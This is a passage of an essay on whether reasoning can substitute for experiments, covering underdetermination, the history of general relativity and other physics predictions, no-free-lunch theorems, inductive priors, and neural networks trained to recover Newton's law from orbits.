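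### Can a reasoner test one hypothesis at a time?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists can never test a hypothesis by itself, because they also need assumptions about their instruments and surroundings to predict anything. When a prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but they can't deduce which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument, now called the Duhem–Quine thesis, to all knowledge. A reasoner that sees two apples fall side by side without visibly moving closer together faces this problem. It can reject the idea that masses attract each other, or keep it and conclude that the attraction is very weak.

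Astronomers faced the same problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory and assumed an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury, but the planet they assumed, Vulcan, does not exist. Both times they assumed an unseen mass, as the reasoner watching the apple would have to, and had to search the sky to find out whether they were right.

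Some philosophers think others have exaggerated the problem of underdetermination. Larry Laudan objects that a response to the evidence can be logically possible without being reasonable. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) argues that the thesis that evidence always underdetermines theory rests on too poor an account of how people reason from evidence. These are good objections to the claim that evidence can never settle which theory to believe, but they don't show that the video could reveal the law of gravity, because a uniform pull is also a reasonable explanation of what it shows.

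There may also be rival theories that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that throughout the history of science, people failed to think of theories that fit their evidence as well as the ones they held, and that later replaced them. A better reasoner would think of more of these rivals. At first this might make it less confident than a human scientist, but it would know better which experiment it needed.

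General relativity had an unsuspected rival of this kind, Type II Newton–Cartan theory, which physicists first published in 2014. It describes gravity without Einstein's relativistic spacetime, yet it gives exactly the same predictions for Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and the reddening of light by gravity (Wolf, Sanchioni and Read, 2023, *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity*). So the three classic tests of general relativity would have supported it equally well. Only gravitational waves, which LIGO first detected in 2015, seem to distinguish the two theories.

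### Theories that no observation could separate

Sometimes rival theories make the same predictions about every possible observation. Newton realised that his theory predicts the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. A natural response, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to drop any claim about the universe's absolute speed, since the theory works just as well without it.

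General relativity has rivals that are harder to dismiss. In Einstein's theory, gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Mulder and Read (2025), in *Is spacetime curved?*, examine a version in which spacetime is flat but has torsion, which means that if you slide two very short arrows along each other to draw a parallelogram, its corners don't quite meet. In the mathematics of the two theories,

torsion scalar = −(curvature scalar) − a boundary term.

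Each theory's equations of motion come from one of the two scalars, and the boundary term doesn't affect those equations, so planets, light and apples move in exactly the same way in both. In a third version, gravity comes from "non-metricity", meaning that an arrow can change length as it moves through spacetime. *On Gauge Gravity's 'Hypermomentum Challenge' to the Geometric Trinity* (2026) considers a recent challenge to the equivalence of the three.

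The philosopher Eleanor Knox argues that the curved and flat versions are one theory in two notations. Mulder and Read reply that her arguments depend on philosophical assumptions that a reasonable person could reject. They also note that the boundary term might have observable consequences in some situations, so the equivalence may not be perfect.

If no observation can separate two theories, experiments won't help anyone choose between them any more than thinking will. This permanent underdetermination limits what anyone can know about the nature of spacetime, but it makes no difference to someone who only wants to predict what will happen or build something that works. The apple video is different, because looking out of the window would show whether the apple was falling in a spaceship or on a planet.

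### Considering a theory and knowing the answer

Another reply is to defend only the weaker claim that the reasoner would have general relativity in mind. A reasoner used to the mathematics of curved spaces might not find Einstein's equation much more complicated than Newton's. Having the theory in mind would be useful even if it didn't seem probable, because the reasoner would know to look at starlight near the Sun.

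The remaining reply is that no real AI system would start with only three frames, and titotal agrees. A system that had learned from physics textbooks would recognise the apple, estimate its size and predict its fall from a single frame. It would need no new experiment to explain the fall, because it would already have Newton's law and the measurements made by Cavendish and generations of astronomers. But if its training data on a new force contained only the equivalent of falling apples, it would still need somebody to build the equivalent of Cavendish's balance.

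## What does the history of physics show about reasoning ahead of data?

Physicists have sometimes worked out how the world behaves years before anyone could check. Einstein developed general relativity, the most famous example, between 1907 and 1915, before most of the observations that now support it were made. But he did have data, some of it extremely precise.

### What Einstein had to go on

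The most important fact behind general relativity was that everything falls with the same acceleration. In Newton's theory, this happens because a body's gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it) equals its inertial mass (how hard it is to accelerate), but the theory doesn't explain why they are equal. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Newton's pendulums confirmed the equality to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later reached one part in a billion with a sensitive balance. Einstein took the equality to mean that someone in a small closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. This idea, the equivalence principle, became the foundation of general relativity. Einstein later recalled that he hadn't heard of Eötvös's results when he thought of it, so the rougher evidence was enough to suggest the idea. Eötvös's more precise result made it safer to rely on.

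The constancy of the speed of light gave Einstein a reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for a change in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found none. This result could be explained without relativity. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink. Einstein instead made the constant speed of light an axiom of his first theory of relativity in 1905. In that theory no influence can travel faster than light, which conflicts with Newton's theory, where gravity acts instantly at any distance.

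The success of Newton's theory of gravity was also evidence, because any new theory had to agree with it wherever gravity is weak and objects move slowly. This requirement ruled out most of the equations Einstein might have tried, but it also misled him. In 1912 he wrote down equations very close to the final ones and dropped them because he could not see that they met it. He returned to them three years later, as Weinstein (2022) describes in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*.

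Finally, there was Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century, which left 45 ± 5 unexplained. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had discovered the discrepancy in 1859, using observations that went back to 1697. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what a draft of the new theory implied. In both the draft and the final theory, the extra movement per orbit, in radians, is

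k × π × A / (a(1 − e²)),

where A is a length proportional to the Sun's mass (about 2.95 km), a is half the long axis of Mercury's orbit (57.9 million km) and e is 0.206, a measure of how stretched the orbit is. The draft theory gave k = 1.25 and the final one gave k = 3. Over Mercury's 415 orbits per century, that comes to 18 arcseconds for the draft and 43 for the final theory.

Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and worked on the draft for two more years. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, call this perfectly rational, because a theory that explains less than half of an anomaly is disappointing but not refuted. He gave up the draft in autumn 1915, mostly because he checked his own mathematics and found that the theory could not handle rotation and that his proof of its uniqueness was flawed. He also cited the 18 arcseconds, but he had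 known about those all along.

### Did the eclipse matter?

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this history to argue that good thinkers need fewer experiments. It says that general relativity went eight years without a test on new data, until the solar eclipse of 1919, but that the delay blocked no real progress. The theory was already "clearly correct," it argues, because it explained Mercury's orbit. On this view, insisting on new observations is a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating.

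The eight years must start in 1911, when Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by half the correct amount. In 1914 German astronomers went to Crimea to test the prediction during an eclipse, but war broke out and Russia arrested them. Brush (2010) points out in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* that accurate observations would have shown twice the bending Einstein then expected. So for the first half of the wait he had the wrong theory, and an experiment could have revealed the error a year before his own reasoning did. He might have ignored the result, as he had ignored the 18 arcseconds.

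From November 1915, Yudkowsky and Soares have a better case. Some philosophers have found it puzzling that old evidence can support a new theory at all. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory T after evidence e is

P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e).

If everyone already knows the evidence e, then P(e) and P(e | T) are both 1, so e doesn't change the probability of the theory T. Bas van Fraassen's answer is that physicists learned in 1915 that Einstein's theory implied the known movement of Mercury's orbit. Physicists learned this by calculation, so it is a clear case of thinking substituting for a new observation. Weinstein thinks van Fraassen's answer is reasonable but incomplete. According to Brush, experts considered Mercury's orbit stronger evidence than the bending of light, because it tested a deeper part of the theory.

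But "clearly correct" is too strong. As a rough illustration, suppose a wrong theory was equally likely to predict any movement from 0 to 100 arcseconds. One in ten such theories would land between 40 and 50 by luck, so the match provides only about 3.3 bits of evidence. Much of Einstein's confidence came from the theory's structure. He wrote in 1952 that the equations would be convincing even without the three classic tests.

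One of those tests also seemed to be going badly. The theory implies that light leaving the Sun becomes slightly redder, but astronomers had looked for this effect without finding it. In a letter of December 1918, Arthur Eddington, the theory's leading supporter in Britain, called their results "rather a severe blow" (quoted in Kennefick 2007, *Not Only Because of Theory*). Most astronomers were then sceptical of the theory or hostile to it. A better reasoner might have realised that the solar measurements were unreliable, but physicists did not settle the matter until the 1960s.

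During the eclipse of 29 May 1919, British astronomers at Sobral in Brazil and on Principe, an island off West Africa, photographed the stars near the hidden Sun. They compared the plates with photographs of the same stars at night. General relativity predicted a shift of 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, and Newtonian attraction half that. One Sobral telescope gave 1.98 and the Principe telescope 1.61. A second Sobral telescope gave about 0.9, but the astronomers discarded its plates as defective. In 1980 two philosophers suggested that Eddington's bias influenced this choice. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, reanalysed the data and found the original analysis sound. Eddington did not make the choice, since a separate team at Greenwich handled the Sobral plates.

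Theorists had started working with general relativity before any of this. Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution of Einstein's equations in January 1916, and Einstein applied them to the whole universe in 1917. Confirmation also didn't lead to rapid progress. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026) describes the usual view that few people studied the theory between the mid-1920s and the mid-1950s. So Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that the wait did little harm, though one reason is that hardly anyone needed the theory for anything practical.

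Engineers needed Einstein's correction for GPS. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Article spotlight* (2026), the first GPS satellite, launched in 1977, had a switch that turned the correction on and off, because some people still doubted it was necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares say instead that the satellites carried two clocks, one with the correction and one without. The physicist Carroll Alley had calculated that clocks in orbit would run fast by 445 parts in a trillion, and the measured difference closely matched this. In one day an error of that size adds up to 38 microseconds, in which light travels about 11 km.

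### Was the leap the hard part?

Zahavy, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a different lesson from Einstein. Newton's theory fitted almost everything, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. It could have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet. Zahavy concludes that Einstein can't have found general relativity by induction (generalising from many observations). He can't have deduced it either, because deduction has to start from axioms, and the hard step was the leap to new ones, especially the equivalence principle. In Zahavy's view, a language model given those axioms could plausibly derive the rest, but it couldn't make the leap itself, because Einstein relied on imagining the physical sensation of falling.

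Zahavy is right that Einstein was not fitting a curve to a large dataset. But the argument is weaker against Solomonoff's broader kind of induction, which compares whole theories by their length and their fit to the data. That comparison favors a theory that makes inertial and gravitational mass equal automatically over one that needs their equality as an extra assumption.

The claim about physical sensation is weaker. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports the objection that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. He didn't need to imagine falling, but he did need quantum theory, which rests on decades of experiments that nobody had done by 1915.

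Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in fixed units. In October of that year, Heinrich Rubens told Planck about new measurements that contradicted the accepted formula at long wavelengths. Planck quickly found a formula that fitted them. He then spent two months looking for a justification, and introduced the units of energy to provide one. This history doesn't support well Balani and Panda's argument that Planck was responding to a mathematical absurdity in the older theory, which implied infinite radiation, and not to a pattern in data. The infinity became a major worry only later.

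In Einstein's case, thinking seems to have been scarcer than data. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that major new theories in physics often begin where data are sparse or misinterpreted. Newton knew that all bodies fall alike, but for 220 years nobody saw this as a clue to a different theory of gravity. A better reasoner could perhaps have reached Einstein's theory a few decades earlier, but probably not 220 years earlier, because it also needed the constant speed of light, which came out of nineteenth-century work on electricity and magnetism.

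### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier used the same reasoning to predict two unseen planets, Neptune, which exists, and Vulcan, which does not. For Neptune, he started with Newton's law of gravity and recorded positions of Uranus going back to 1690. He guessed the unseen planet's distance from a pattern in the spacing of the other planets, then used Uranus's departures from its expected path to calculate where the new planet should be. Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune on the first night he looked, 23 September 1846, within one degree of the predicted place. Planets stay close to a single circle around the sky, so a prediction that accurate left Galle only about 1/180 of the circle to search. However, the orbit Le Verrier calculated for Neptune was about 20% too large.

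In 1859 Le Verrier explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by assuming one or more unknown bodies closer to the Sun. He again had Newton's law and a long series of good observations. A country doctor reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun, and Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers looked for the planet, named Vulcan, for decades without a confirmed sighting. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the anomaly of 43 arcseconds per century, so there was no longer a reason to believe in Vulcan.

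No one could tell from the two calculations alone which planet existed. After the success with Neptune, even an excellent reasoner in 1859 would probably have considered Vulcan likely. It might also have considered a change to the law of gravity, but it would still have wanted someone to look. In both cases, astronomers used the calculations to decide where to point their telescopes, which made the deciding observation much easier. They found Neptune in one night, but ruling out a planet that doesn't exist takes far longer.

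### Predictions from mathematics

Paul Dirac wanted an equation for the electron that obeyed both quantum mechanics and special relativity. The equation he published in 1928 had unwanted extra solutions. In 1930 he suggested that these described protons, the only positively charged particles then known. Other physicists showed that the particle would need the same mass as an electron, so in 1931 Dirac instead predicted a new particle, the first example of antimatter. Carl Anderson photographed its track in 1932 while studying cosmic rays, though he had not been looking for it.

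Einstein had also failed to trust his own equations. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts, he found in 1917 that they did not allow a static universe containing matter, so he added a term to make one possible. In 1929 Edwin Hubble's observations of distant galaxies showed that the universe was expanding. Better thinking might have helped both men, because the calculation was already done and they had misjudged what it meant.

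The Higgs boson took much longer to confirm. In the early 1960s, the most elegant theories of forces seemed to require force-carrying particles with no mass, but a force with a very short range needs heavy ones. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several others independently showed that a field filling all of space could supply the mass, and Higgs noted that this field would have its own particle. The theory did not predict the particle's mass, so experimenters ruled out one range of masses after another. In 2012, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider, a 27 km ring near Geneva, found the particle, which has about 133 times the mass of a proton.

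Similar reasoning has led very able people to predictions that failed. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a grand unified theory, in which electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces are aspects of a single force. The known particles fitted neatly into it. The simplest version implied that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10³¹ years. In the 1980s physicists monitored 3,300 tonnes of water in an Ohio salt mine. The water contained about 10³³ protons, so around 100 should have decayed each year, but the physicists found no convincing sign of any decay.

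Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, also had good arguments behind it. It would explain why the Higgs boson is so light, and it offers a candidate for dark matter, the unseen mass that seems to hold galaxies together. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partners, but so far it has found none. The theory could still be right, because the partners could be too heavy for the collider to produce.

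Einstein spent about thirty years, until his death in 1955, looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism. He relied on mathematical simplicity, as he had in 1915, but largely left out quantum mechanics and the nuclear forces, which other physicists were discovering during those years. No single experiment refuted his attempts, but they never yielded a successful new prediction. The comparison with 1915 is useful because the same person did the reasoning. He was older, which may have mattered, but he also had no clue as good as the equality of inertial and gravitational mass.

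Such ideas can also be impractical to test. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Will LLMs get us the Missing Data for Solving Physics?*, the physicist Brian Greene has said that testing string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces, would take a particle accelerator as big as a galaxy.

### How often does it work?

We can't use famous cases to estimate how often reasoning ahead of data succeeds, because physicists remember the successes and forget most of the failures. We would have to count everyone who tried. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein to show how much smart people can deduce from very limited observations, and one success is enough to show that such deduction is possible.

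A fairer sample is the physicists who were trying to reconcile gravity with relativity just before 1915. Max Abraham, Gustav Mie and Gunnar Nordström proposed theories, and so did Einstein, whose 1913 draft was wrong. Weinstein notes that Nordström's theory was simpler than the draft and had almost the same observable consequences. Neither explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and in 1913 no data could decide between them. If we count one theory for each of the others and two for Einstein (the draft and his 1915 theory), one out of five was right. Even that rate is probably too generous, since historians study this group because one of its members succeeded.

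A more recent example involved many more proposals. In December 2015 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at one energy. Over the next eight months theorists wrote about 500 papers on possible causes, many of them proposing new particles. More data then showed that the excess was a statistical fluctuation. Many of the theorists were only exploring possibilities, and a better reasoner would have taken the chance of a fluctuation seriously and written fewer papers. It is harder to see how better reasoning could have ruled out the simplest grand unified theory, which fitted what physicists knew in 1974 and failed only because experiments monitoring large tanks of water didn't find protons decaying at the rate it predicted.

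## Can strong prior assumptions stand in for data?

Einstein used mathematical simplicity to decide which theories to try and which to believe. His trust in simplicity was an assumption that did not come from any measurement, and it served him well in 1915 but badly afterwards.

Every learner, whether a person or a program, prefers some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call these preferences inductive biases, and a prior expresses them as probabilities. If a strong enough prior could replace most of the data, a good thinker might need very few experiments.

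### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a proof that in a world where every possible rule is equally probable, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases they haven't seen. For true-or-false questions, that average is 50%.

For example, three bits can form eight inputs, from 000 to 111. A rule labels each input true or false, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose a learner sees that 000, 001, 010 and 011 are false and 100 is true. Eight rules fit these labels, because each of the other three inputs could still be true or false. One learner concludes that an input is true whenever its first bit is 1. Another concludes that 100 is the only true input. The table shows how many of the three unseen inputs each learner gets right under each of the eight rules.

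| True labels of 101, 110 and 111 | "First bit" learner | "Only 100" learner |
|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | 3 | 0 |
| true, true, false | 2 | 1 |
| true, false, true | 2 | 1 |
| false, true, true | 2 | 1 |
| true, false, false | 1 | 2 |
| false, true, false | 1 | 2 |
| false, false, true | 1 | 2 |
| false, false, false | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

No other learner can do better. On each unseen input, four of the eight rules that fit the first five inputs give "true" and four give "false", so any guess is right under exactly four of them. The same argument works for any labels on the first five inputs, so every learner averages 50% on the unseen inputs over all 256 rules. More data wouldn't help, because the two rules that remain after seven inputs disagree about the eighth.

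The theorem also applies to the usual way of testing theories. Scientists often choose between learning methods by cross-validation. They hide part of the data and keep the method that best predicts the hidden part. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines a scientist who instead keeps the method that predicts the hidden part worst. Averaged over all possible rules, this scientist does as well on new cases as one who uses cross-validation.

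People often confuse Wolpert's 1996 theorem, which is about drawing conclusions from results, with a theorem about choosing the next experiment that he and William Macready published in 1997. The 1997 theorem applies to optimisation, where a searcher wants to find the best value without necessarily being able to predict the others. Averaged over all possible functions, every method that never repeats a measurement does equally well. The Claude agent that typically found the best of 28 wells around its seventh request could do so only because the results on the plate followed some pattern it could exploit. If the results had been shuffled randomly among the wells, no strategy would have beaten picking at random.

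### Is the world that irregular?

Giving every rule the same probability is a very strong assumption, even though it sounds neutral. It makes each label an independent coin toss, so the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. In such a world, astronomers could predict eclipses only by an enormous coincidence.

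A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shows how much depends on the regularity of the data. They trained neural networks to recognise images, then repeated the training with random labels. The networks fitted both sets of labels almost perfectly, but they could classify new images only after training on the real labels.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real data are usually regular in much the same way. They measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Simple data are rare among all possible data, since fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length have a program even 20 bits shorter than themselves. Yet Goldblum and colleagues could greatly compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried, even counting the size of the network compressing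 them.

Goldblum and colleagues also turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into an image with one pixel per column. They then gave the images to a type of network designed for photographs. The network predicted well even though neighbouring pixels in these images have no special connection. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to the network's general preference for simple patterns.

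Language models also seem biased toward simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that need longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. So a learner can have a useful prior before it sees any data, although the people who designed it had already seen a lot of data.

Wolpert had already objected that an earlier argument of this type simply assumes a particular prior and then shows that some methods suit that prior. Showing that the world doesn't give all rules equal probability doesn't tell us which method to use, since a regular world could still favour the "only 100" learner.

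Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that every learner a computer can run must fail on some regular data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any computable method that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a program can produce a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence follows a definite rule, but the method never learns to predict it. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, but only because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction.

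A third reply, from Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn's *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), is that no known theorem shows that simple models are more accurate on new cases. The classical theorems concern how flexible a whole class of models is. For example, the curves sin(αx) look very simple, with only one adjustable number, α, but the right choice of α can make them fit any pattern of true-or-false labels on arbitrarily large sets of points. What counts as simple also depends on the choice of language, as it does in Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that "the data are simple" is a substantive assumption, which might be true partly because of how people collect and organise data.

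These replies are right that the preference for simplicity needs evidence. Goldblum and colleagues provide some, and it makes the no-free-lunch theorem a poor reason for pessimism about learning. But the datasets they used are a favourable sample, because people collected them expecting to find something to predict. They are weaker evidence about a field where nobody yet knows which quantities matter.

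### How much data does a good prior save?

Learning theory can put a number on the value of a prior, by extending the earlier formula for short rules to any hypothesis. Suppose that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right and has prior probability P, and that the learner picks the most probable hypothesis that fits all the examples. As before, ε is the error rate that the learner will tolerate on new cases of the same kind, and δ is the chance of being misled. The learner then needs no more than

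m = (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

independent examples.

The proof takes three steps:

1. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). For the m above, this equals P × δ.
2. At most 1/P hypotheses can be at least as probable as the true one, because the probabilities add up to no more than 1. The learner will never choose a less probable one, since the true hypothesis always fits.
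3. The chance that any of these 1/P hypotheses is bad and still fits is therefore at most (1/P) × P × δ = δ.

The table uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The last column is for noisy data, where even the best hypothesis makes some errors. It uses a formula that Goldblum and colleagues quote, and shows how many examples are enough to ensure that a hypothesis's error rate on new cases is at most one percentage point higher than on the examples.

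| Prior probability of the hypothesis | Examples needed without noise | Examples needed with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 69,600 | 3.5 million |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 7,200 | 360,000 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1,700 | 84,000 |
| 1/2 | 370 | 18,000 |

Raising the prior from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰ reduces the number of examples needed by about 98%. In the column without noise, each doubling of the true hypothesis's prior probability reduces it by 69. The simplicity of the true hypothesis matters only if the learner's prior favours simple hypotheses. The learner needs only 370 examples to learn a rule that takes 4,000 bits to write down if its prior gives that rule a probability of one half.

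Even when P is almost 1, the formula requires about 300 examples. A single hypothesis that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 298 tests in a row, so fewer tests can't rule it out with 95% confidence. A learner who trusts the prior could reasonably stop earlier, or do no tests at all, but would be relying on the prior being right. A learner who uses the full number of examples needs more of them if the prior is bad, but is still unlikely to accept a bad hypothesis.

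### Why is one example sometimes enough?

Scientists often generalise from far fewer than 300 examples. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general rule, while in other cases a vast number of instances with no known exception establish very little. When a careful chemist reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, people accept that other samples will have them too. They are less sure that all crows are black, despite having seen a great many black ones.

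John Norton, the philosopher who rejects the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory, answers that background facts justify the inference. One of his examples is the melting point of bismuth. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature. So if one pure sample melts at 271°C, we can conclude that all pure samples do. The same reasoning fails for wax, because "wax" names many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, and only facts about chemistry explain why one is good and the other bad.

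Before taking any measurements, a chemist is nearly certain that every sample of bismuth melts at the same temperature, so a single measurement is enough to find it. This prior assumption saves a lot of work if it is true, but such assumptions often have exceptions. Chemists know that many substances usually crystallise in one characteristic form. In 1998, about two years after the HIV drug ritonavir was launched, a second, less soluble crystal form appeared, and the manufacturer had to withdraw the capsules.

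Norton thinks that a preference for simple models relies on an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that choosing from a limited class of models protects a learner from mistaking noise for a pattern, even if the world isn't simple. That is correct, but a limited class might contain no good model. To choose a class that contains one, the learner needs to know something about the subject, which is close to Norton's point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly describe many standard learning methods as taking two inputs, the data and a set of candidate models. The method can be general, but somebody has to supply suitable candidates.

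### Priors as stored data

Background facts usually come from earlier observations. Chemists learned that elements have fixed melting points by melting many samples of many elements. Someone who now measures bismuth's melting point only once is relying on that work.

Evolution is an older source of prior assumptions. Chicks less than a day old avoid stepping over what looks like a steep drop, although they have never fallen. They inherit this caution because, over many generations, animals that lacked it were more likely to die, so the data behind it came from their ancestors' lives. But animals can inherit only a limited amount this way. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits, and most of those bits have nothing to do with what a person expects of the world.

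AI systems depend heavily on the written record. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) notes that language models draw on mankind's previous experience, because nature and people produced their training data. So when a language model needs only seven measurements to find a good reaction condition, part of what looks like thinking is stored data from old experiments, which takes the place of new ones.

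When we count the data that a prior saves, we should include the observations used to arrive at it. Suppose that a prior reduces the number of examples needed from 69,600 to 1,700, but earlier researchers made 67,900 observations to arrive at it. The total for the first problem is still 69,600, so nothing has been saved. The saving comes when others reuse the prior, and it can be huge, because thousands of laboratories can use the same fact without collecting the data again. But the saving is limited to what past observations cover, and for a new virus or an unfamiliar material, they may cover only loosely related cases.

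Thinking can still greatly affect how much a reasoner learns from existing evidence. Einstein, for example, developed general relativity partly by thinking about the long-known fact that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. To measure how much thinking contributes, we would have to compare how many new experiments different reasoners need when they all start with the same evidence, because comparing a well-read system with an ignorant one would mostly measure the value of reading.

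### Two attempts to get Newton's law from orbits

Two recent experiments show what can happen when a learner has plenty of data but an unsuitable inductive bias. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, would make the same step from orbits to a force. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. It learned to predict the planets' positions, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation.

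The researchers then trained the network further on a small sample of the true gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions for our solar system were poor. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for formulas to find what law the network's predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and didn't depend on distance. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

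Nobody could have worked out the size of the force in this test from the orbits alone. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the simulated orbits did not, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the larger test by supplying the force at two points on each orbit. The only thing left to find was how the force changes with distance, and the network still failed. The result shows that near-perfect prediction is not enough, though it doesn't rule out that some transformer could find the law.

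In the follow-up, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and built three assumptions into a similar network:

- **Nearby positions are similar.** The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and had to learn from data which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous numbers instead.
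- **Past positions may contain small errors.** With continuous numbers, small mistakes built up until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network much more stable.
- **Only the recent past matters.** The researchers let the network see only the last two positions, not a long history.

The network given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. The network given only two encoded the force more accurately than the ellipse, and the researchers could read the force from its internal activity with an accuracy (R²) of about 0.999. They describe the first network as Keplerian and the second as Newtonian. Neither network stated a law, and the researchers acknowledge that they found the force because they knew what to look for.

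The third assumption did much of the work. If t is the short time between positions, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t².

A network that sees two positions lacks only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It more or less has to calculate the acceleration to predict the next position well. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's equations have this form. Their task was also simpler than the original, with one planet and a central body that always had the same mass. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of built-in knowledge can achieve what training on billions of tokens did not, but that knowledge came from physicists.

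A learner without this knowledge could try many history lengths and keep the best, which takes surprisingly little extra data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that 20,000 test examples are enough to choose among 100 million models, with 99% confidence that the winner's error rate on new cases is within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. But here the learner would have chosen the wrong network for finding Newton's law, because the one with the long history predicted the orbits more accurately. Fitting a whole ellipse makes small errors in individual positions matter less. To see the advantage of thinking in terms of forces, the learner would need a different kind of observation, such as a planet that passes close to a second massive body and leaves its ellipse.

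## Which facts can be derived and which have to be measured?

Even if Liu and colleagues' network had written out Newton's law of gravity in full, nobody could have used the law to work out how many planets the Sun has or how heavy they are. These are contingent facts, which the known laws permit but do not imply. The physicist James Hartle points out in *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe* that a cat, a cannonball and an economics textbook all fall with the same acceleration in a vacuum, but we learn very little from this about cats, cannonballs or economics.

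How much a reasoner must measure depends on the kind of fact it wants:

| Kind of fact | Example | What a perfect reasoner could conclude from the laws alone |
|---|---|---|
| Law | All bodies fall with the same acceleration in a vacuum | Everything that follows from it, including consequences nobody has noticed |
| Constant | The strength of the electromagnetic force | How atoms would behave at each possible strength, but not which strength is the real one |
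| Initial condition | The speed and direction of a thrown ball | The path that each possible throw would produce, but not which throw somebody made |
| Result of history | The sequence of the human genome | That such a molecule could exist, but not its sequence |

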